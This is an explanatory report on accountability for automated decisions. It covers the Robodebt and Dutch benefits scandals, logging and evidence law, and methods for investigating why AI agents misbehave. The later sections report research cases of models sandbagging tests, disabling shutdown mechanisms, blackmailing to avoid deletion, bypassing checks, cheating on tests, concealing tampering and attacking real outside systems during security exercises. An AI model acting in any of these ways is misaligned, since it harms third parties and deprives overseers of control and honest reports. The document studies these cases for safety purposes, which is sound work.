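Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed part of her report. In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate because it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals* (2024). The NACC reversed that decision after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest.

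In March 2026, the NACC (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) describes how Mark Withnell misled officials who were preparing a cabinet submission in 2015, and how Serena Wilson misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. Andrew Wilkie (2026), a member of parliament, criticised the lack of criminal referrals.

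The NACC cleared Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that he had received misleading advice, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Holmes had been harsher, finding that Morrison had failed in his responsibility to ensure that cabinet was properly informed. A later minister read out that passage in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The two findings are compatible, because a minister can neglect a duty without acting corruptly.

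### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or made them repay childcare benefits they should have kept. Parents who could not document a small part of their own childcare costs might have to return a whole year's benefit. Many fell deep into debt.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. It scored each application from 0 to 1, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these staff could not see why an application had scored highly. For some years the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful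 uses of nationality data.

The model selected people for checks, but officials decided to stop payments and demand the money back. They interpreted the law strictly, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until October 2019. The model played no part in some of the worst cases. In 2014 a fraud team targeted a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020.

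A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents. The state promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each. The government resigned in January 2021, and that same month prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

If staff had known the reasons for each score, they might have noticed that citizenship was affecting whom they checked. But the parents also needed protection from a rule that turned small mistakes into large debts, and from officials who assumed fraud.

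### Have explanations helped people overturn decisions?

There is little evidence so far that a right to an explanation helps people overturn decisions. No public body appears to count how many people ask for an explanation, get a useful answer and then win their case. CK waited more than five years between the Austrian judgment of 2019 and the CJEU's ruling. The ruling dealt with the information the agency owed her, and it did not give her the phone contract.

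According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner distinguish enforcing Article 86 from contesting the decision itself, so a bank could explain a refusal properly and still refuse the loan.

In its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC warns that without clear guidelines Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation". BEUC wants explanations to contain enough information for people to recognise a possible breach of the law and complain to a regulator. It also wants a fixed deadline for companies to justify any refusal to explain a decision. These proposals address a real weakness, but BEUC supports them with legal arguments and gives no data on whether better explanations change outcomes.

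In Australia, people had more success when they challenged the legality of the decisions. From 2017 some welfare recipients persuaded a tribunal that averaging did not prove they owed anything. The government dropped those debts but continued the scheme for everyone else. In 2019 Deanna Amato brought a test case in the Federal Court, and the government conceded that her debt had no proper legal basis. A group action led to a settlement of A$1.2 billion in 2020, mostly refunds and cancelled debts. Lawyers then sought more compensation, using evidence from the royal commission about what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

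An individual explanation is more likely to help when the mistake is in the person's own data. The woman whose file listed the debt of someone with the same name could correct the record and apply again, without having to show that the bank's rule was unlawful.

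## What records can an investigation rely on?

CK could not tell whether the credit agency's explanation was true without seeing the scores the agency had used. Investigators face the same problem after a crash or an AI agent's mistake, because they depend on whatever records the system and its owners saved.

### What each record can show

| Record | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
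|---|---|---|
| Vehicle event recorder | Speed, braking and accelerator position just before a crash | What the driving software detected or planned |
| Server log | When a request arrived, which service handled it and whether it failed | Often the content of the request |
| Transcript | An agent's inputs, written reasoning, actions and results | Whether the written reasoning led to the action |
| Tool-call record | What the agent asked a browser, bank or database to do, and the reply | Why the agent asked |
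| Model version record | Which model, settings and system prompt were in use | How that version behaves in new situations |
| Training record | The data and methods that shaped the model | Which examples produced a particular behaviour |
| Internal documents | What staff knew, tested and decided | What the system did on the day |

Records are most useful when different parties hold them. If an agent's transcript ends with "refund sent" and the bank has no record of a matching payment, an investigator knows that one of the two records is wrong.

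### The ethical black box

Large aircraft began carrying flight recorders in 1958. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry an equivalent device that continuously records sensor readings and relevant internal data. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and so to establish who was responsible.

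*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft technical standard. The recorder timestamps each entry and can store camera images, the movements the software commanded, and the movements the robot made. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. Each entry includes a checksum, a short code calculated from the data, which reveals accidental corruption but would not stop a skilled forger.

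The draft has a field for each decision and the reason for it, but the field is optional. A robot could therefore meet the standard and still leave investigators with a precise record of its movements but no reasons for them.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident used to test a data recorder. Volunteers played warehouse staff, one of whom, "Paul", wore a powered exoskeleton for lifting boxes. In the script, Paul scuffled with a colleague, who fell. Later a box fell on Paul and knocked him out. Two volunteer investigators, who did not know the script, interviewed the others and studied the recorder's data, 12 measurements taken once a second.

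Every reading dropped to zero at the time of Paul's accident, so the investigators correctly concluded, with high confidence, that the exoskeleton had lost power. They could not establish whether Paul had pushed his colleague. The data showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but a fault had kept the muscle sensors' readings out of the record. In addition, a shove can take less than a second, so a recorder that samples once a second might miss it.

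### What the law requires systems to record

A flight recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours of data, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). Event data recorders in American cars keep far less. Federal rules don't require carmakers to install one, but nearly all do. These recorders must store readings such as speed and braking twice a second for the five seconds before a crash.

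NHTSA research found that five seconds of data was often too short to cover the critical moments of a crash at a junction. In 2024 the agency raised the requirement to 20 seconds, at ten readings a second. Carmakers objected that they would need more memory, and more backup power to save the data if a crash cut the electricity. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed little new hardware. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gives the industry more time, requiring a quarter of a large manufacturer's new vehicles to comply from September 2028 and all of them from September 2031.

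Event data recorders in cars save data only after a serious jolt or when a device such as an airbag fires, so they save nothing when a car illegally passes a school bus. The rules also don't require them to store what driving software detects. In the Tempe crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, a standard recorder could have shown the Volvo's speed, but not that the software kept reclassifying her.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted rules that should fill part of this gap. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that self-driving vehicles must carry a data storage system for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, summarises a proposed amendment to the draft that would have required camera images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a triggering event. The United States supported the rules, but they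 will not bind American carmakers unless NHTSA adopts them.

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of system but is less specific. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The Article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Their logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result. Such logs would have made it easier to count Rite Aid's false matches. For a hiring tool, the provider must work out which events are relevant, and the Article does not mention model versions or written reasoning.

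Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. Deployers have a similar duty. Six months may be enough for a regulator that acts on an incident report, but CK's dispute lasted for years, and the claimants in the Key Largo crash needed about five years to recover the Tesla's data. The logging duties are among the postponed rules for high-risk systems, which will not cover most chatbots and office agents.

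### Which records separate one cause from another?

Ezell and colleagues match possible causes of an agent's error to the records that could reveal them. System factors are the training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors concern the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors can occur when the agent observes something, interprets it, decides what to do or acts.

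Suppose an AI agent in a museum's office receives a forged £4,800 invoice that looks like one from the museum's glazier. When the agent enters the payment, the bank's software returns a warning that the account name does not match, but the agent pays anyway.

| Possible explanation | Type of factor | Record that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The museum had told the agent to clear every invoice by five o'clock | Contextual: task | The user's instructions |
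| The scaffolding dropped the bank's warning before it reached the model | System: scaffolding | Scaffolding logs and the model's full input |
| An update had made the model less likely to ask for confirmation | System: training | Change log and access to the earlier version |
| The model treated the mismatch as a harmless abbreviation | Cognitive: understanding | Transcript, followed by reruns |
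| The model recognised the risk but put the deadline first | Cognitive: decision-making | Transcript, followed by reruns |

An investigator could start by looking for the bank's warning in the model's full input, since the bank's records show that it sent one. If the warning is missing, the museum needs to repair the scaffolding, and retraining the model would not help. If the warning did reach the model, she still has to find out why the agent went ahead.

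The chain of thought might include the sentence "The name is probably an abbreviation." That would suggest the agent misunderstood, and she could test this by running it again with a clearer warning, and then with no deadline. More than one explanation may be true, since a deadline can have a greater effect on a model that an update has made less cautious.

### Three investigators and one incident

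The museum could read its agent's transcript but probably not the model's weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* classifies investigations by what the investigator can access. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access covers records of the model's use, such as prompts, logs and tool calls, but not its internals. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs.

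In the paper's invented example, a financial advice firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. The assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks, then triggers an unauthorised transaction. Someone might have poisoned the model's training data, planted a false document among those the assistant consults, or hidden instructions in its input. A model update or weak payment controls could also be the cause.

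| Investigator | Evidence | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (white-box) | Weights and training data | The steering is linked to poisoned training examples | High |
| Advice firm (grey-box) | Prompts, documents, tool calls and payment-control logs | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the steering, and the payment controls ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator (black-box) | Reported outputs and tests on a stand-in model | The assistant systematically steered clients, for an unknown reason | Low |

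The findings are consistent, and the firm's explanation is still needed alongside the provider's. If the payment controls ran as configured and an unauthorised transaction still went through, the firm had probably configured them badly. A report based only on the poisoned training data would leave that out.

"High" confidence may be generous, because the paper warns that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce. The provider could strengthen its case by retraining the model without the suspect examples and checking whether the steering stopped. The provider also has a stake in the answer, so an admission that its own training data was poisoned would be easier to believe than a finding that the customer's documents were at fault. Nobody has yet tested the paper's method on a large set of real investigations.

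### Missing versions and unrepeatable outputs

The regulator in the example later learns that the provider has updated the model, so it can no longer be sure that the system it examines is the one that misled the clients. The paper therefore calls for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. A provider could do part of this by logging a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights with every request. But a fingerprint only identifies the old model, so the provider would also have to keep a copy and let investigators run it.

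The model's internal activity may last no longer than a single request, and the full text that the software assembled for the model is usually lost unless someone has set up logging. Training data lasts much longer, but the provider normally holds it. According to the paper, the people who first notice the harm therefore often can't get the best evidence of its cause.

Even with the right model and the full input, a rerun may turn out differently because of chance. Suppose the museum's agent has a 1% chance of ignoring the bank's warning on each run. There is a 37% chance that 100 reruns would never show the error, and an investigator would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reruns without the error therefore do not prove that the transcript is wrong, because the error may simply be rare.

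### The Horizon case

From 1999 to 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that relied on data from Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. The Post Office prosecuted one of them, Seema Misra, for theft after Horizon showed a shortfall of about £74,000 at the post office she ran in Surrey. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more of Horizon's data but did not get all they needed. Days before the trial, the Post Office's lawyers received a document describing a bug in Horizon, but the defence never received it. In 2010 a jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

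In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled in the sub-postmasters' group action that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra and 38 others in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found it impractical. The presumption saves time when nobody has a reason to doubt a record. But to challenge the presumption, a sub-postmaster needed Horizon's error records, which the Post Office and Fujitsu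 controlled.

Access to the error records would have helped Misra more than restoring the old rule, which might not have prevented her conviction. Prosecutors could often satisfy that rule with a statement from someone familiar with the computer, and Fujitsu's staff were willing to vouch for Horizon.

The presumption is even less useful for machine learning, where a computer can work correctly and still produce a wrong answer. The delivery robot's computer did not malfunction when it classified the cyclist as a pedestrian. A court would need to know how often the software makes that mistake in the rain.

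In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption, in criminal cases, that computers work correctly. The ministry suggested focusing on software-generated evidence and excluding routine digital material such as text messages and photographs. Photographs from a phone that uses AI to alter them would be hard to classify.

### The proposed American rule

American courts already examine whether an expert's methods are reliable, but a party may try to avoid that test by presenting a machine's output without an expert. In August 2025 a committee of the federal judiciary published a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 to close this gap. If the output would count as expert opinion coming from a human witness, the judge would have to apply the same tests, checking that it rests on enough data and on reliable methods soundly applied to the case. The output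 of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

The public could comment on the proposed rule until 16 February 2026. Under the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027, because the Supreme Court must approve it and Congress must have time to block it. The rule would suit software that estimates whether a voice belongs to a suspect, but it might not cover a system like Horizon, because a court could treat a list of transactions as an ordinary business record.

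Neither the English presumption nor the American proposal specifically addresses a system that can change its own records. AI agents have sometimes falsified accounts of their own work, so a company should store their logs where the agents cannot write to them. The one-way connection in the ethical black box offers similar protection.

### The privacy cost of keeping logs

Transcripts from an AI agent doing office work may contain staff emails, customers' bank details and medical information. Keeping them for years would help investigators but would also expose more people if someone stole the files. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with some approved business customers under which they normally kept nothing.

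Keeping logs for thirty days would probably be enough for the museum, which would soon hear from an unpaid glazier, but not for a rejected job applicant who learns months later that others like her were also turned down. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an incident needs investigation or an agent does risky work, such as handling money. Incident reports could then include redacted logs, and investigators could have access to the full versions.

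A company could also delete the content of old transcripts but keep the model version, the settings, and the time and type of each tool call. An investigator could then tell which model made a payment and when, but not whether it had received the bank's warning.

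## How can one find out why a language model acted as it did?

Even with a complete transcript, the museum might not learn why its agent paid the forged invoice despite the bank's warning about the account name. Several motives would lead to the same payment, and the reason the model wrote down may not be the real one.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay by a group of AI safety researchers, describes a hypothetical company that catches its model deleting code that monitors it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it would find a way round the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive safeguards. The researchers use the term "model forensics" for investigating why a model acted as it did.

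They call a harmful act misalignment if the model knew that it violated the user's intent, and a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm. If the museum's agent took the mismatched name for a harmless abbreviation, it made a mistake. If it recognised a probable fraud and knew the museum would want it to stop, the payment was misalignment. Some cases fit neither definition well. For example, the agent might have seen the risk but wrongly believed that the museum cared more about its deadline.

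### Alarming actions with innocent explanations

The essay lists ten cases in which a model's behaviour looked sinister until someone investigated it. In one, the language model DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading a document about how the score would be used. According to the document, developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50% and would train it to lose the skill. R1 often gave wrong answers on purpose, apparently to protect itself. But its chain of thought showed that it was unsure whether the user wanted a low score, and the essay concludes that it often read the document as an instruction to do badly. When the researchers removed that ambiguity, deliberate underperformance fell from 60.5% of runs to 4.2%.

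In another experiment, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, although their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. They stopped doing this once the instructions made clear that the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, invented web search results when the real ones contained false and damaging claims about the company. It had mistaken the claims for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, and Anthropic had trained it to ignore such attacks.

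Other explanations are less comforting. In 86% of runs of one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed a sentence urging the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. The sentence clearly made blackmail more likely, but it cannot explain why the model still blackmailed people in 18% of runs without it. Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because its drive to finish the user's task outweighed its caution about the risks. That motive is better than an intent to sabotage, but it could cause just as much damage.

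The researchers chose these ten cases to make a point, so the list does not show what share of alarming behaviour is innocent. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise notes that a model might delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding. It also reports the criticism that researchers find such behaviour by searching for it, so it is unclear how often it happens in ordinary use.

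Some models misbehave after writing that they are in a simulation. This is a weak excuse, because models sometimes write the same thing during real work. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), UK AISI therefore recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has identified the test as a simulation.

### Forming and testing hypotheses

The same researchers set out a two-step method in a 2026 paper with the working title *Model Incrimination*. An investigator first reads the chain of thought to form hypotheses about why the model acted as it did. The investigator then works out what each hypothesis predicts and tests those predictions, mostly by changing the prompt or the model's surroundings and running the model again.

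The researchers practised on six simulated tasks in which models use tools and sometimes behave worryingly. The tasks include a coding job that tempts a model to take a shortcut and a close variant of R1's arithmetic test. The paper also covers reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task properly. The researchers found that leading models did this strategically and weaker ones did not. Nobody knows the true cause of a model's behaviour in these tasks, so the researchers looked for agreement between experiments that were unlikely to share the same flaw.

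According to the essay, a good practice task resembles real work, makes the user's wishes clear, can be completed honestly and does not push the model towards misbehaving. Cheating on an impossible task, for example, is weak evidence of what a model would do if it had a choice.

Suppose an investigator reruns the museum's agent 200 times in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent pays |
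|---|---|
| Original invoice and deadline | 24 (12%) |
| No deadline | 22 (11%) |
| An account name that nobody could take for an abbreviation | 2 (1%) |

The deadline seems to matter little. She would expect the large fall in the last row if the agent had taken the original name for an abbreviation. But the new name also makes the fraud more obvious, so it might deter an agent that had noticed the original risk and accepted it. She would need another test to separate these explanations, such as giving the agent a harmless reason for the original mismatch and seeing whether its reasoning changes.

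An edit can also appear to have no effect because something else in the prompt produces the same behavior. In earlier experiments, the researchers asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking money from investors. A file showed that the company's main client used the company's product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed its concerns in the email. Moving the story to Sweden reduced this only to 59%, a difference that could be due to chance, so the country seemed irrelevant. But once the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change cut disclosure from 19% to 3%.

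### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

Reading the chain of thought is the easiest method, and it can suggest explanations that nobody would have thought to test. Few investigators, for example, would have guessed that Claude had mistaken damaging claims for an attack. The essay argues that even a perfect tool for answering yes-or-no questions about a model could not replace its written reasoning, because the investigator would not know which questions to ask.

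The typical mistake is to accept a model's stated reason for an action as its cause. When researchers asked Kimi K2.5 to justify its edits to the investors' email, it mentioned protecting investors every time, the law in 97% of cases and ethics in 84%. Ethics was the least cited of these three reasons, yet removing the ethical problem had a much larger effect than any other single change, reducing disclosure from 65% to 35%.

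An investigator can also question the model. In its assessment of four security incidents involving its models, Anthropic describes cutting off a transcript at a chosen point, inserting a message from a human and recording the reply. This can reveal information that the model did not write down while working, but the answers depend heavily on wording. A model asked "What's going on?" often replied differently from one asked whether it had a connection to the real internet.

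How a question refers to the model can matter as much. In another of the researchers' earlier experiments, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number using unreliable hints. In about 77% of runs it cheated by opening the file that contained the answer. When asked afterwards whether its own solution was legitimate, it said yes about 80% of the time. When the researchers described the same conduct as someone else's, the model never called it legitimate. The model may have been making excuses, or the first-person question may have led it to defend what it had already written. Either way, an investigator who asked only one version of the question would have got a misleadingly clear answer.

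Both methods depend on the model being honest and knowing why it acted. A sincere model can still give a false account, as people sometimes do. Training may help models give more accurate accounts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) reported in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that models trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour became substantially better at it, including in situations the training had not covered.

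### Rerunning an altered transcript

In resampling, an investigator changes the text before a chosen point in the transcript and runs the model many times from that point. This does not require the model to explain itself. Anthropic uses another language model to check whether each new run contains the harmful action. If a run continues for several steps, a model must also simulate replies from websites and other tools.

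The method can locate the sentences that influence a decision. In one experiment, DeepSeek R1 found a note supposedly written by an earlier copy of itself. The copy admitted making a test too easy, to prevent an accurate assessment of the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. It did so in only 7.4% of runs when the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead, so its behaviour depended strongly on who had tampered with the test.

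The researchers then resampled R1's reasoning, replacing any sentence about the earlier copy's identity whenever one appeared. Concealment fell from 46.9% to 33%, so those sentences contributed to the behaviour, but most of it remained without them. R1 might have been responding to the note itself without stating the connection.

An altered transcript can mislead because it still contains everything the model did before the chosen point. If the museum's agent has already approved ten doubtful payments, it may approve the eleventh partly because it is continuing a pattern. An investigator who starts at the eleventh could miss what caused the pattern. The imitation tools may also behave differently from the real ones. The essay recommends saving the files the agent worked on as well as the transcript, but even these cannot recreate an outside website as it was on the day.

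### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

In the essay's best-documented case, a model avoided tedious work. The researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a small programming job. It had to set up an automatic check for type errors, such as using text where the program expects a number. Then it had to add a file and commit it, which means saving it to the project's official record. The project already contained many type errors, so the check blocked the commit.

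Kimi could either fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work" and "My approach is more proper than the user's".

These remarks suggested that Kimi was avoiding effort, but it might instead have misunderstood the job. The researchers also wanted to know whether it had acted against what it knew the user wanted. They compared the predictions of each explanation with what Kimi did.

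| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi was avoiding effort | The fewer errors there are to fix, the less often it will go round the check | The rate fell smoothly as the number of errors fell |
| Kimi thought it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the situation in the third person, it will sometimes advise leaving them | It never did |
| Kimi knew the user would disapprove | Given a choice of how widely a reviewer should look, it will choose a narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work | The researchers saw no such pattern |

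Caution could also explain the first result, since fixing fewer errors means changing less of someone else's code. But Kimi never advised leaving the errors alone, which a cautious model should sometimes have done. Together, the two results are good evidence that Kimi was avoiding work.

The evidence about whether Kimi expected disapproval is much weaker. Kimi may have suspected a test and behaved well during the review. It may not have understood that a narrow review would hide the shortcut. Or it may have known that the user would object but been unwilling to cover anything up, since a model, like a person, can break a rule openly.

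*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a later study, shows that this last possibility is realistic. It gave models programming tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Kimi K3, a newer model, cheated in 83 of 120 runs by rewriting its solution to pass the faulty test. In 70 of those runs, it explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, cheated in all 120 runs and never explained the conflict. Kimi K3's explanations would make its cheating much easier to catch, but its solutions still violated the specification.

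The more likely a test was to reveal a cover-up, the more it should reassure an investigator when it finds none. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that Kimi knew the user would disapprove, and that a model that didn't know would never choose a suspiciously narrow review. If a model that knew would choose one in nine out of ten tests, not seeing one lowers her estimate to 9%. If it would do so in only two out of ten, her estimate falls only to 44%. The researchers did not know which rate was closer to the truth. They concluded that Kimi's laziness was real, that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, and that they could easily be wrong.

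Researchers could make the test more informative by trying it on a model deliberately trained to misbehave in secret. If the test exposed that model, a clean result for Kimi would be stronger evidence that Kimi does not secretly misbehave. Even then, a more capable model might misbehave only when its misconduct could pass for a mistake.

### Looking inside the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, then turns the results back into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that translates activations into readable text. An investigator might run it on the activations from when the museum's agent read the bank's warning, and find a description such as "a possible fraud". That would be a reason to doubt an explanation about abbreviations.

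The tool can also produce a plausible description of something the activations do not contain. Anthropic therefore compares its output with that of a simpler tool, which scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. Neither tool relies on the model's account of itself, and Anthropic regards agreement between them as meaningful evidence, though still hard to interpret.

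Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools for reading a model's activations help explain its behaviour. They built an automated system that looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses and ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case, changing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour returned. In one case, misleading names in code caused a model to make a programming error. Another AI system then predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. It always saw the transcript, and in some trials it could also use one of three such tools.

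None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never whether the feature had caused the behaviour. In the museum's case, a tool might detect the deadline and the bank's warning in the model's activations without showing which had determined the model's decision about the payment.

Most of the behaviours in the study were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools might do better on elaborate deception or detect a belief that doesn't appear in any transcript. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims about beliefs often imply claims about causes. For example, learning that a model thought it had permission is reassuring only if the model would have stopped without it. They recommend treating causal claims drawn from these tools as "suggestive evidence" and checking them by experiment where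 possible.

Investigators can also experiment on the activations directly. In one OpenAI study, fine-tuning a model, or training it further on selected examples, had made it behave badly. The researchers compared the model before and after fine-tuning to find the internal features that had changed most, then strengthened or weakened each of these and measured how the model's behaviour changed. This gives direct evidence that a feature can influence the behaviour. However, testing every feature is impractical, so the method can miss an important one that changed only slightly.

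Interest in these tools is growing because written reasoning may become less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the work of the Anthropic team that studies models' internals. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult. It has had more success translating activations into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools, but as of December 2026 the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

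Anthropic still trusts reading the chain of thought and asking the model questions most, although these are the methods that depend on the model's honesty. Its researchers have the most experience interpreting what these methods produce, and they find that resampling and activation tools are sensitive to technical choices and leave more room for interpretation. This is a reasonable view of today's tools, but experience does not help much when a model sincerely gives the wrong reason. A well-designed resampling experiment should then count for more than the model's answer.

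### Searching the training data

Explaining what a model was doing doesn't explain how it came to behave that way. If the museum's agent ignored the warning only after an update, an investigator could run the old and new versions on the same invoice and then examine what the model had learned from the update.

AI systems can help search training examples. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), GPT-5 examined sets of 1,000 training examples, typically reading 100 to 200 from each set, and reported patterns that might cause misalignment and how common they were. It also looked for triggers, which are cues that switch on an unusual behaviour. In one set it found widespread flattery that endorsed whatever the user already believed.

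A search like this can miss rare examples. If only five of the 1,000 contained a trigger, a random sample of 200 would miss all five about a third of the time. GPT-5 could also search by keyword, but that helps only if there is some clue about which words to look for.

Investigators can also easily mistake a suspicious pattern in the training data for the cause. Suppose the museum's model had seen many examples in which an assistant met a deadline by skipping a check. Those examples might have taught it to ignore the bank's warning, or the habit might have come from another stage of training. The developer could test this by retraining the model without those examples, but retraining a large model can be very expensive. When Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning it had found in one model, it could not identify a single root cause.

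### Do models have motives?

All these methods assume that a model has a reason for acting. The essay sets out Lindsey's objection to this assumption. A model may be "split-brained", with one part of the network producing an action while another part represents the same action as wrong. Influences from the underlying language model may also shape the assistant's actions without appearing in its own account of them. An investigator who asks what the model "really wanted" may then be looking for something that does not exist.

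The researchers reply that their approach does not require models to have human-like desires. They define a motive as a simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour across many situations. This resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. For example, a chess player takes this stance when she expects a computer to protect its queen.

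On this definition, "Kimi is lazy" can be tested. If true, Kimi should also take shortcuts when translating a long document or checking hundreds of references, and should do so more often as the work grows. If it cuts corners only when fixing type errors, "lazy" is too broad. The researchers found that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and was very hard to stop by changing its instructions, but most of the cheating disappeared when it played against a human. This finding helps predict when the model will cheat, whether or not it cares about its opponent.

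The reply works less well for the distinction between misalignment and mistakes, which depends on what the model knew. Kimi K2 Thinking usually defended opening the file with the secret number when asked about its own conduct, but never when asked about someone else's. More experiments could establish exactly which questions produce which answer, but they might not show whether the model knew it was cheating when it opened the file.

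## What did the 2026 investigations of AI agents find?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during security tests. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had hacked into another company to cheat on a test, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, and AISI disclosed one on 4 August.

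The tests were hacking exercises, in which an agent typically has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Testers usually switch off the filters that stop a model from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure its full ability. An agent that attacks the practice target is therefore doing what it was asked to do. Investigators had to explain why some agents went on to attack people and companies outside the exercise, and determine whether the agents knew they were doing so.

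### Anthropic withdraws its first explanation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers the three incidents from July and a fourth that the company found in August. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside firm. The instructions did not state which systems the agent could attack. They stated that the agent had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

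In the most serious incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The repository removed the package within an hour.

In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. The models had regularly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they attacked real targets because they believed this. In September it withdrew that conclusion, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It explained that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly.

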